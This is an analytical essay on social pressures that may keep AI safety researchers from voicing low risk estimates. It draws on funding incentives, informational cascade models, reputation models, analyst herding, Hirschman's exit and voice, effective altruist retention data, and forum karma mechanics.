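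The organisers seem to have anticipated Prendergast's problem. They kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not write to suit a particular judge's beliefs. They also disclosed that the judges' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent, so an entrant who wanted to flatter the panel would not have known which number to choose.

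Open Philanthropy announced the winners in September 2023. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to these essays:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. People who expect either great wealth or death soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise, and they had not risen enough.
- Quintin Pope, later the co-author of "AI is easy to control", disputed an argument from human evolution. Humans became vastly more capable in a short time, and some researchers infer that AI systems will suddenly outgrow their training in the same way. Pope replied that humans made this leap because they began to pass knowledge between generations, and that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove.

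David Wheaton won a second prize of $37,500 for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1 per cent chance of learning to deceive their trainers by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for using historical comparisons to estimate the risk. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates each received $25,000. Most of the winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous, or that AGI would arrive later, than many people in the field expected.

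Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts had put it at 3 per cent. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

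The judges were more reserved about whether they had changed their minds. They did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and said they had sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement gave no figures for how much any judge's estimate had changed. The FTX Future Fund had planned a stricter test in 2022, with prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that shifted its staff's estimates past stated thresholds, but it collapsed before awarding them.

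Open Philanthropy's giving to AI safety has risen steeply since the contest, but this does not show that the judges ignored the winners. AI systems improved rapidly in the same years, and someone who lowered her estimate in 2023 could have had good reasons to raise it again by 2026.

The contest did reverse the usual incentive, since an entrant gained nothing by telling the judges what they already thought. But more than a hundred people or teams entered, so the average entry earned less than $2,250. If a researcher whose livelihood depends on a $300,000 grant thinks that open dissent would reduce her chance of renewal by ten percentage points, she expects to lose $30,000 by speaking. The ten points are invented, but even a one-point fall would cost her $3,000, more than the average prize. A contest is therefore most attractive to people who do not depend on the funder.

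The funder's regular grants are better evidence that it tolerates dissent. Open Philanthropy supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Ben Garfinkel directs, and AI Impacts, where Katja Grace published her objections to the standard argument. It helped pay for the superforecasters' tournament before giving the tournament a prize. It also supported Epoch AI while Besiroglu and Erdil worked there. In October 2025, six months after the two men founded Mechanize and angered much of the movement, Coefficient Giving still presented Epoch as one of its grantmaking successes.

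These grants make it hard to believe that the funder systematically punishes people with low estimates. They are weaker evidence about how it treats an unknown applicant who has not published. Garfinkel and Grace had reputations that protected them, and Epoch produced data that was useful to people with any view of the risk. A junior researcher may know about all these grants and still leave her doubts out of an application, because she does not know who will read it and loses nothing by omitting them.

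Coefficient Giving could reduce this temptation without holding another contest. It could tell applicants that it won't ask for their risk estimates, or give longer grants so that researchers don't have to worry about renewal each time they publish. It could also fund more forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, since a grantee whose forecasts come true depends less on having a funder who agrees with her.

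## What does it cost to contradict the field's senior figures?

A grantee who contradicts her funder may lose money, while a junior researcher who contradicts a famous colleague may lose only his good opinion. That can still be enough to keep her quiet. Outsiders can rarely tell when this happens, because she also has an honest reason to agree with him. He has probably thought about AI risk for longer and heard more objections, so his estimate is evidence she should take into account.

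A researcher who adopts a senior figure's estimate because he probably knows more is deferring honestly. If she agrees aloud because disagreement would look bad, she is saying something she doesn't believe. Honest deference is much easier to defend, but it can also mislead a whole group.

### How honest deference can mislead a group

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing one after another between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51 per cent chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes in. The second person's tip favours B, which cancels out the first person's tip, so she goes by the original odds and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so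 the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons as she did. The rest do the same, and all hundred eat at A. Had the second person followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after her.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave this pattern its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade begins when a person does best to copy those before her regardless of her own information.

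We can calculate how often a cascade settles on the wrong answer. Suppose researchers take turns saying whether the risk from AI is high or low. Before anyone has evidence, both answers are equally likely to be true. Each researcher then gets private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. If the earlier answers and her own evidence balance out, she follows her own evidence.

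The first two researchers then report their own evidence. The probability that both are right is 4/9, and the probability that both are wrong is 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, their statements cancel out, and the third researcher reports her own evidence, as the first did. If the first two agree, she follows them even when her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The others therefore learn nothing about her evidence from her statement, so the fourth researcher is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. Two matching right answers are four times as likely as two matching wrong ones, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. Adding a thousand more researchers would not help, because they would only repeat what they had heard. In the model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, undecided people toss a coin instead,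 and the group settles on the wrong answer two times in seven.

The researchers in this example are acting rationally, not out of timidity. Each would be wrong one time in three if she trusted only her own evidence, so she improves her chances by following the others. But when she does, the researchers after her don't learn what she knew.

The result would be very different if the researchers could see each other's evidence. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), concludes that people who see all the evidence eventually settle on the right answer. If 101 researchers shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

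A senior figure can start a cascade alone. Suppose that her evidence is right three times in four, that she speaks first, and that twenty junior colleagues follow, each with evidence that is right two times in three. Each junior colleague sensibly gives her word more weight than their own evidence, so all twenty agree with her, and the group is wrong one time in four, just as she would be alone. If all twenty had written down their evidence before she spoke, and the group had given hers a little extra weight, it would have been wrong only about one time in twenty. Banerjee reached a similar conclusion about his own model, in which people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing what anyone else chooses.

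Cascades are also fragile. Even when a thousand people agree, their agreement rests on the evidence of the first one or two, so a little new public evidence can overturn it. But contradiction alone may not be enough. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that later speakers treat a break from the consensus as a mistake and learn nothing from it. A dissenter in their model would have to show people evidence they can judge for themselves.

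AI safety researchers publish their arguments at length, so they see more than each other's conclusions, though not all of each other's evidence. They also give probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or no. If a researcher hears 30 per cent from everyone before her and says 27, her colleagues can guess that her own evidence points to a lower figure. A cascade is more likely where people face a simple choice, such as whether to make AI safety a career, and others see only what they chose.

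### Whom researchers defer to

The best data on deference in the field concern AI timelines, forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) asked people who had no time to form their own view to say whose view they had adopted, instead of just giving a median of 2040. Otherwise, a newcomer who hears the same date from five colleagues may think they reached it independently, when all five took it from one report. Clarke suspected that the same habit would improve discussions of p(doom).

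Clarke also asked readers to fill in a survey, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong did so in October 2022. They named up to three people whose views on timelines they relied on most. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast for Open Philanthropy. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

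Relying on four or five people is better than relying on one, but their opinions may not be independent. When Clarke and his collaborator analysed the answers, they tried grouping Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions. One reader suspected that some respondents had named a lesser-known person who was relying on one of the famous ones, so that the survey understated how much people defer. Even so, the reader was surprised by how many different people the respondents named.

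The survey may also overstate how many people think for themselves. Readers pointed out that people in this community like to have their own view, and may claim one even in an anonymous survey. The respondents were volunteers, and they were asked about timelines rather than risk. The results support the conclusion that a handful of people had a large influence on what others believed about timelines in 2022, but they don't show how large that influence was or whether it was the same for risk.

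People may not know when they are deferring. In a discussion of Clarke's post, a commenter argued that someone who hears a technical reason for a forecast may think the reason persuaded her, when she accepted it because of who gave it. Clarke replied that he had often done something like this himself. If the commenter is right, publishing arguments protects the field from deference less than it seems to, because a junior researcher can follow every step of a long argument and still take its most important assumptions on trust.

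She may be right to trust him. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* is by someone who used to wonder whether anyone had carefully checked the movement's main ideas, including the claim that AI is a major existential risk. He became more and more impressed by its leaders after he got to know them and started work at Forethought, a research organisation close to the movement. His testimony is useful because he has seen how they make decisions. But people who find the leaders' thinking poor are less likely to take such a job, so we should expect to hear more from insiders who were impressed.

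### Stating an independent impression separately

Effective altruists have a partial remedy, which is to keep two estimates. An "independent impression" is what a person would believe on the arguments alone. Her "all-things-considered" belief also accounts for what other people think and how far she trusts them. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*, the idea seems to have come from a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed, by Rolf Nelson, who wanted a term for the first kind of opinion. Few people used the distinction until about 2017, when Katja Grace wrote several posts applying it and Gregory Lewis separately proposed "credence by my lights" for much the same thing.

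In *Independent impressions* (2021), Michael Aird recommended distinguishing your own impression from the belief you hold after taking other people's views into account. He tried to keep track of both, to say which one he was reporting, and to feel comfortable stating his own impression even when better-informed people disagreed with it.

Suppose a junior researcher would put the risk at 4 per cent on the arguments alone, while her senior colleagues say 28. She trusts their judgement more than her own and gives their view three quarters of the weight, so her all-things-considered belief is 22 per cent. If she reports only the 22, she is honest, but her colleagues will count her as one more person who roughly agrees with them. If she reports both numbers, they learn that someone who has studied the arguments finds them much less convincing than they do. She can still use the 22 to decide what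 to work on.

One commenter wanted to go further and let people choose their careers by their independent impressions, so that the field's work would reflect everyone's evidence. The reply was that it would be very inefficient for everyone to become well informed on every question that affects their career, especially as the movement grows and its members specialise. An engineer building a monitoring tool, for example, can make better use of her time than by estimating the probability of human extinction herself. This means, though, that many of the people who appear to support the prevailing estimate have never tested it, and a survey that asks only for their all-things-considered belief will not reveal this.

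Reporting both numbers also makes disagreement a little less awkward, because a researcher who says "4 on my own, 22 overall" shows some respect for her colleagues' judgement. It is still awkward, because her colleagues can see the low number and some may wonder what is wrong with her.

### When an honest answer looks like bias

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows how the fear of losing credibility can silence someone with no selfish motive. Its example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she tells a policymaker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on everything else. She and the policymaker want exactly the same things, but she may still recommend affirmative action against her own judgement so that he will listen to her in future.

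Joan could face this problem in AI safety. Her director must decide how much to spend guarding against a threat from AI, and asks her whether it is serious. Her evidence is right three times in four. The director thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Joan is fair-minded and a 20 per cent chance that she would call any threat minor because she is impatient to build more powerful systems. He expects a fair-minded researcher to report her evidence honestly. Later he finds out whether the threat was serious.

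| Joan's answer | How the threat turned out | Chance, in her director's eyes, that she is fair-minded |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious" | Serious or minor | 100% |
| "Minor" | Minor | 75% |
| "Minor" | Serious | 50% |

Joan's reputation falls from 80 to 75 per cent when she calls the threat minor and turns out to be right. Her correct answer is still weak evidence of bias, because a biased researcher would have called the threat minor every time and a fair-minded one only three times in four. If she calls the threat serious, nobody will suspect her of bias, even if she is wrong. If the truth never comes out, as with most estimates of extinction, calling the threat minor lowers her reputation to 67 per cent, and no later event will restore it.

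Joan can protect herself by always calling the threat serious. But her director can work this out, and then he learns nothing from her answer, even when she means it. Morris proved that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser conveys no information in the first round. Honesty also matters least in that case, because the present decision is relatively unimportant. Joan might therefore speak frankly about whether to release a dangerous model but give the expected answer when someone asks for her p(doom) over lunch. No decision depends on the lunch conversation, though newcomers may form their idea of the prevailing estimate from many conversations like it.

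A director who ignored Joan's reputation might do no better. Some advisers really are biased, and Morris pointed out that suspicion has two benefits. It makes biased advisers give less biased advice, because they want to appear fair, and it helps the listener identify them. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice.

A high estimate can be just as awkward to give if the director is worried about alarmists, who call every threat serious. Morris considered a listener who suspects bias in both directions. An adviser who can give only two answers can answer honestly, but if she can choose from a wider range, as with a probability, the answers will tend to cluster in the middle. A group that is wary of both complacency and alarmism would therefore hear many estimates close to the prevailing one, whatever its members believed.

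Morris's adviser worries about seeming biased, but a junior researcher with a low estimate may worry more about seeming ignorant. Morris cites earlier work on this fear by the economists Scharfstein and Stein, who noted that managers who want to look clever will sometimes say what everyone expects. The researcher's colleagues may have some grounds for suspecting ignorance. In Severin Field's survey, the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety, so a listener who guesses that a sceptical stranger hasn't read the arguments will often be right. The guess is unfair to someone who has read them all and found them weak, and she can correct it only by explaining herself at length to people who may not have the time.

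As with funders, the problem largely disappears when an adviser can prove what she knows. Morris assumed that the adviser's information is "soft", meaning expert judgement that nobody else can inspect.

### What happened to bold stock analysts

Nobody appears to have measured how AI safety organisations treat junior staff with unusual risk estimates. Economists have measured something similar among stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage firms. The forecasts are public, employers can soon compare them with actual earnings, and researchers can see which analysts later lose their jobs.

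Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew this. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer.

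The direction of the disagreement mattered too. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. The link was stronger when the analyst's own firm had underwritten the shares, meaning it had helped to sell them. An employer may therefore forgive an unusual forecast that is good for business. If the parallel holds in AI safety, this would favour low risk estimates at a company about to release a model and high ones at a group that campaigns against it.

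The comparison between analysts and AI safety researchers may not hold. The evidence on analysts is correlational, and those who make bold forecasts may differ from their colleagues in other ways that annoy employers. Forecasting is also an analyst's job, whereas many AI safety researchers never have to state a risk estimate in their work. On the other hand, a bold analyst can hope that the next earnings report will prove her right, and a researcher with an unusual estimate of extinction risk can't hope for anything similar.

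### Finding a senior ally

The field's senior figures disagree so much in public that it is hard to argue they enforce a single view. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree widely, Garfinkel and Grace kept their standing after they published their doubts, and the answers at the 2026 summit covered almost the whole scale. A junior researcher can therefore usually point to someone important who agrees with her.

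People also contradict each other so routinely on the EA Forum that it is hard to imagine such disagreement damaging anyone's career. One commenter on the post *Broad timelines*, for example, accepted many of its points and its apparent thesis, but argued that most people should do the opposite of what it implied and focus on the possibility that powerful AI will arrive soon.

A senior ally makes dissent less risky. When Joan called the threat minor and the truth never came out, her reputation fell to 67 per cent, because her director expected only half of fair-minded researchers to give that answer. If he knows several respected people who think the threat is minor, he may expect four in five to give it, and her reputation then falls only to 76 per cent. He also has less reason to think she hasn't understood the arguments.

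But a junior researcher's ally has to be someone her colleagues respect. At a safety organisation, she gains little by pointing out that Yann LeCun agrees with her, since many people there think he has misunderstood the problem. An ally who works elsewhere also doesn't help her much if her manager's estimate is the one that affects her next project.

The leaders could also disagree widely with one another even if many junior researchers defer to them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch sought to explain "localized conformity", in which people behave alike within a group but differently between groups. If each research organisation had its own small cascade, started by its founder, the senior figures would disagree widely while most of their junior colleagues repeated what they had heard. Independent thinkers who weighed the same evidence differently could produce the same spread of opinion.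 To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask junior staff at several organisations for their independent impressions and check whether these resembled their own leaders' estimates more than other people's. Even then, a close match could arise because people choose to work with those who already agree with them.

It is therefore hard to argue that fear of senior figures has kept the whole field on one wrong estimate. It is still reasonable to think that a junior researcher is most likely to keep quiet when her group is small and like-minded, when she cannot show that she is right, and when no one her colleagues respect has already said the same thing. The last condition holds for anyone with a new argument, because no senior figure can have endorsed it yet.

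## Does effective altruist or rationalist identity delay leaving?

A researcher who disagrees with everyone she respects at work may still stay for years if those people are also her friends and housemates. Hirschman described this kind of member in his chapter on loyalty, where he drew a curve showing how protest changes as disagreement grows.

A made-up example shows how the curve works. Suppose we measure a member's disagreement with her group from 0 to 100. Belonging is worth 50 to her when she agrees completely, and 1 less for each point of disagreement. Her best alternative is worth 20. Based on these values alone, she should leave once her disagreement passes 30. If her attachment to the group is worth another 40, she will stay until her disagreement passes 70.

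Hirschman was interested in what she does between those two points. She becomes unhappier than someone without the attachment would, because that person would have left, so she argues harder and looks for new ways to be heard. Perhaps at 60 she threatens to leave, and her arguments then carry more weight. If nothing changes, she leaves at 70.

Hirschman thought it was useful for loyalty to delay leaving, because the delay gives a group a chance to correct its mistakes before it loses its best critics. In his view, loyalty does the most good when groups are so similar that a member could easily switch, which is also when it looks least rational. An engineer who could do much the same work at METR or Redwood Research might move after her first serious quarrel if she felt no attachment to either. If she had nowhere comparable to go, she would probably stay even without that attachment.

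### When joining or leaving is costly

Loyalty can delay argument. Hirschman thought that a member who has given up a great deal to join a group has a motive not to notice that it is getting worse, since she would have to admit that joining was a mistake. She may therefore stay quiet for longer than an ordinary member. He expected her to argue harder than the others once she could no longer ignore the trouble, because reforming the group could still make her sacrifice worthwhile.

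If leaving would mean losing her friends or her livelihood, her position is also weaker because she cannot credibly threaten to leave. Joan was in the same position because she had no job offer.

Hirschman based his idea about difficult entry partly on a psychology experiment. Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), invited 63 college women to join a group that discussed the psychology of sex over an intercom. A third of the women, chosen at random, joined without a test. Another third had to read five mildly sexual words aloud to the male experimenter, and the rest had to read him twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was a live meeting. Aronson and Mills had in fact recorded it beforehand and made it as boring as they could, with three students mumbling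 about the sexual behaviour of animals.

The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, for a maximum of 255 points. The average was 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. (The two parts of the 167 add up to 170, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong, but the error is too small to matter.) The difference between the severe and mild groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the mild group and the group with no initiation was not.

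Aronson and Mills explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A woman who had embarrassed herself to join a dull group could ease that discomfort by deciding that the group was not so dull. Random assignment ruled out the alternative explanation that people who accept a hard initiation are keener to begin with.

The finding has held up reasonably well, though its explanation is less certain. *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) used electric shocks instead of obscene words and again found that people liked a group more after a harsher initiation. Kamau, in *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and paid some of them a reward for completing it. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they got the reward. This makes the result harder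 to apply to AI safety, where people who make sacrifices to join often also receive a good salary.

*Counterfinality* offers a different explanation, that people expect something to work better if it harms their other goals. They may think that nobody would put up with a humiliating initiation unless the group were worth joining. On this account, a doctor who gave up medicine for AI safety might conclude that such a painful choice must do a lot of good.

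Cognitive dissonance theory has also had a setback. Researchers in many laboratories repeated a 1983 experiment in which people wrote essays against their own opinions, and failed to reproduce its main result (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). Sleegers et al. (2024), who did not test initiations, stressed in *When Replication Fails* that they had tested one major method and had not disproved the theory.

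Studies outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports a survey of 146 current and former members of American fraternities and sororities. Those who felt that their initiation had shaped who they were tended to identify more strongly with the group (a correlation of 0.43). But devotion to the group may itself lead members to remember their initiation as important. *Explaining Lifelong Loyalty* describes earlier findings on painful group experiences as mixed.

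Even if the 1959 result is sound, Aronson and Mills measured how much people liked a group after hearing one recording, not whether anyone stayed or argued. Hirschman's claim that difficult entry leads to more forceful argument later is therefore a conjecture. He seems to have recognised the gap, since the last appendix of his book, written with the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder, is a design for an experiment on whether a severe initiation makes people more active in trying to change a group.

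### Friends, housing and moral purpose

Effective altruism has no initiation, so a person can read a book, donate to a charity and call herself an effective altruist the same day. People who go further often make sacrifices gradually, such as changing their degree, giving away a tenth of their income or moving to Berkeley. Someone who has done all this because of AI risk may not want to discover that the risk is small. But she chose to make these sacrifices and was probably more convinced of the risk than most people beforehand, so they may not be the reason if she is slow to leave.

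Leaving also becomes harder. *The ones that walk away*, an EA Forum post from January 2023, is an invented conversation between Alice, who is leaving the community, and Bob, who is staying. Alice lists group houses, shared offices, student groups and conferences with afterparties as signs of a close-knit community. She says she gets upset when people criticise EA and finds herself defending arguments she would otherwise reject. Her attachment has affected her judgement as well as her willingness to leave, much as Hirschman feared.

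Bob warns Alice that she may do less good if she stops meeting other effective altruists. She answers that a church might say the same to someone who stops attending. In the comments, the post's author said that people need to feel they can leave without violating their moral commitments. Alice is disillusioned with the movement after "recent events", presumably the collapse of FTX two months earlier, but she would still happily work for some EA organisations. AI risk is not one of her reasons for leaving.

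A researcher who disputes AI risk may find it hard to separate her job from her friendships. If she tells her housemates that AI is unlikely to kill anyone, she also tells some of them that they have built their lives around a mistaken fear. A 2024 exchange on LessWrong shows how personal this disagreement can become. One commenter wanted the movement to accept that people will stop at different points on the way to its stranger conclusions, and worried that too many were going all the way to AI. Another took him to mean that believing in the danger was crazy, and replied that this was frightening to hear because he expected AI to kill him and everyone he loved. The first commenter explained that he did not think working on AI was crazy. Both were polite, but a dissenter who reads the exchange might decide not to raise the subject with her housemates.

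### Why people left or stayed

The LessWrong exchange followed a podcast episode by two friends, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. In *Why I quit effective altruism* (2024), Van Nostrand said she had announced her departure on Facebook about five months before. The two recorded the episode so that she could try to persuade him to quit and he could try to persuade her to return.

She left because she thought effective altruists did not care enough about the truth, not because of AI risk. She called AI safety EA's most important topic, though she wondered whether it had also poisoned the movement. She had felt uneasy for years but said nothing publicly until she could document a clear case of vegan advocates in the movement playing down the health risks of the diet. She left when she thought her warnings had achieved nothing. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism,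 one of the movement's main organisations, replied at length that some of her criticisms were exaggerated and that her picture of student recruitment was out of date.

Her path resembles Hirschman's curve, with a long period of unease, then argument, then departure. She said she could push so hard because she knew the movement well and had income from outside it. Many members lack that advantage, and she asked who could change the movement if even she could not.

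Telleen-Lawton stayed, but said in his own post, *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, that he would have left too if he had had her experience. The two agreed that he should challenge the movement to meet his standards of integrity and leave if he gave up hope that it would. This is close to the threat that Hirschman expected from a loyal member, although one person's threat puts little pressure on a movement of thousands. A board member of Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of several leading EA organisations, admitted in the discussion to not knowing how to use the position to improve the movement.

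Van Nostrand kept arguing about effective altruism after she left the movement. In January 2025, she and a friend released *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* and thanked the EA Infrastructure Fund for paying for their work, so the movement was funding a critic who had left it. They published another recording, *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*, that April.

Yarrow Bouchard's departure had more to do with AI. In early 2025 Bouchard wrote on the EA Forum about having lost heart for a movement that had once mattered a great deal. The first of many reasons listed was that AGI had come to dominate the movement. Bouchard strongly disagreed with predictions that AGI would arrive soon, and noted that 80,000 Hours and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, had turned almost entirely to AGI. Bouchard concluded, "now I just disagree with most of what effective altruism is about".

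Bouchard's views on charity had changed little since about 2015, when the movement was mainly concerned with global poverty. The disagreement grew because the movement changed. Their disagreement about AI was over when AGI would come. Bouchard gave no probability of catastrophe, but someone who does not expect AGI soon has less reason to fear it soon. Bouchard also objected to the growing influence of LessWrong's culture, to the way people responded to reports of sexual harassment and racism, and to a lot of the jargon. Bouchard might have tolerated the interest in AI if the movement had kept its old culture.

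*Why I'm leaving*, which was published anonymously, also complains that the movement had turned from concrete projects to research on the possible effects of future technologies on hypothetical beings, and that its members kept accepting smaller probabilities in exchange for larger imagined benefits. This dispute is about which small chances deserve money, and people who agree on every estimate could still have it. The author planned to keep donating but to stop using the name "effective altruism". A community builder replied that several people had said similar things and that many were already leaving.

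The author had never posted much and did not mention a job in the movement, so leaving was fairly easy. The departure also seems to have had little influence. One reader strongly downvoted the post because it repeated familiar conclusions without evidence.

### How many people leave

If identity holds people in the movement, those with the closest social ties should be the least likely to drop out. The available figures are rough, but they fit this. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) estimates a five-year dropout rate of 20 per cent for the 2,000 most engaged effective altruists and 10 per cent for people who were highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated. It counts people as having dropped out only if they had both stopped engaging with the community and stopped doing work that the community considers high-impact.

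*Empirical data on value drift* reports a similar pattern among its author's contacts. About 30 per cent of the more involved people drifted away, compared with 60 per cent of the less involved. Many left after a life change such as a new job, marriage or children. The author suspected that the true rates were higher because he tended to befriend dedicated people. *EA Survey 2018 Series* mentions a much lower early figure from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. It counted 1.7 per cent of members leaving each year, or about 8 per cent over five years, but members can keep the pledge without having any friends in the movement.

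*Retention in EA* compared Todd's 20 per cent with dropout rates in other groups. Over five years, 54 per cent of highly involved young people in Southern Baptist megachurches dropped out, as did 14 to 26 per cent of vegetarians and 15 to 51 per cent of the volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign. The author guessed that EA was slightly better than average at keeping its most engaged members, but warned that the estimates were uncertain and perhaps not comparable. A reader pointed out that the church figure included people who had only become less involved. Most of them would not count as dropouts under Todd's definition.

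None of these studies asked people what they thought about AI. Todd's definition of a dropout excludes a researcher who decides the risk is tiny and takes a job in advertising but still goes to EA parties, as well as one who stops believing in the danger but keeps her job and says nothing. The figures also date from before the FTX collapse and before the movement's attention shifted heavily to AI.

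The gap between 10 and 20 per cent doesn't show that friends keep people in the movement, because Todd's lower estimate was for people who were enthusiastic as well as socially integrated. People who like a movement make friends there, and they might stay just as long without those friends.

### Do they stay because they still agree?

In the example with the 100-point scale, someone whose disagreement is 20 stays even without any attachment to the group, because belonging is still worth 30 to her and the alternative is worth only 20. Her attachment matters only once her disagreement has passed 30. To show that identity delays leaving, one would need to find people who passed that point and stayed.

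Many dissenters on AI risk have probably not reached the point where they would want to leave the movement. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent, while her colleagues put it at 25, can still believe that 2 per cent is appallingly high, that donors should choose charities carefully and that animals matter. Garfinkel and Grace therefore did not need to be especially loyal to stay in the field. A dissenter who thinks the risk is higher than her colleagues do has even less reason to leave a movement that takes it seriously, though she may leave an employer she considers reckless.

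How much identity delays leaving also depends on what a member is attached to. A commenter on Telleen-Lawton's post distinguished "cause-first" members, who belong because the movement supports the right causes, from "member-first" ones, who care most about how its members treat each other. The commenter was cause-first and thought Van Nostrand was member-first. Telleen-Lawton preferred to contrast people who put integrity first with those who put impact first, but the commenter's distinction is useful here. A cause-first member who decides that AI risk is negligible loses much of her reason to belong as the movement's money goes to AI. Identity should delay her departure far less than that of a member-first member, who can think her friends are wrong about AI and still want to live with them.

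The leaving posts offer some support for the idea that ties to the movement hold people back from leaving. Van Nostrand had outside income, and *Why I'm leaving* came from someone who had been only a marginal participant, so both could leave more easily than someone who depends on the movement for salary and housing. But people with more to lose are also less likely to publish a farewell, so they may be leaving just as often without announcing it.

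### Does the habit of changing one's mind make leaving easier?

Effective altruists and rationalists admire people who change their minds, so a member can present her departure as an example of the community's values. This should make leaving easier. Readers of *The ones that walk away* praised its kindness and recommended similar posts, including one called "It's ok to leave EA". One commenter, who had returned after a year away from the movement, advised anyone who felt they needed a break to trust that feeling.

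The Mechanize founders had a rougher reception than Alice, who wanted to keep doing good in some other way. They planned to speed up a technology that many of their critics feared. A dissenter who thinks AI risk is low may therefore get a warmer farewell if she goes to work on malaria than if she joins a company that makes AI more capable, even if her opinions are the same in both cases. She also has less need to leave if her friends respect her for lowering her estimate and explaining why.

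Van Nostrand left effective altruism but remained active among the rationalists, whose standards of honesty she preferred. A researcher who leaves because she no longer believes in the danger from AI can't make the same move so easily, because many rationalists believe in that danger too. The two groups also overlap, and one commenter guessed that a third of rationalists are effective altruists. She might have to leave both and make new friends to find a community where her estimate is ordinary.

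## Do forums and criticism contests give dissenters influence?

A researcher who disputes a risk estimate can publish her objections on LessWrong or the EA Forum in an evening, before she gives up her friends or her job over it. Both forums are free to use, have no referees, and reach many of the people she disagrees with. Making it this easy to argue should encourage voice over exit, but a post may still have no effect on anyone.

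### What happens to a dissenting post

A post's score from readers' votes, called karma, largely determines how long it stays on the front page. The two sites share software, and on both, users who have earned more karma have stronger votes. An ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with at least 1,000 karma. Users can also cast a "strong vote", which is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 9 from one with 10,000.

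Suppose a newcomer posts an argument that the risk from AI is tiny. Ten other newcomers give it ordinary upvotes, and two veterans, each with 10,000 karma, give it strong downvotes. The newcomers add 10 points and the veterans subtract 18, so the post scores −8 and few people see it, although ten of its twelve voters liked it. Two friendly veterans could just as easily raise the score of a post that ten newcomers disliked. It is reasonable to give more weight to people who have written useful things before, but they earned that weight from the community's votes, so the system favours people whose writing the community already likes.

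Respected dissenters have little to fear from LessWrong's voting system. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster received hundreds of points there, and so did Pope's rebuttal of Yudkowsky.

The first few votes can also influence later ones. For "Social Influence Bias" (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments finished with scores about 25 per cent higher than comments the researchers had left alone. A random downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. This suggests that a dissenter's post may recover from an early downvote, though no single vote on that site could count for 9 points.

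In 2022 both forums added a separate agreement vote on comments. Readers can now vote that a comment is worth reading and also that they disagree with it, and the second vote doesn't affect the comment's karma. This lowers the penalty for dissent. A researcher whose comment gets 30 points for karma and −20 for agreement knows that readers valued it but were not persuaded. Before the change, she might have seen a score near zero and concluded that nobody cared.

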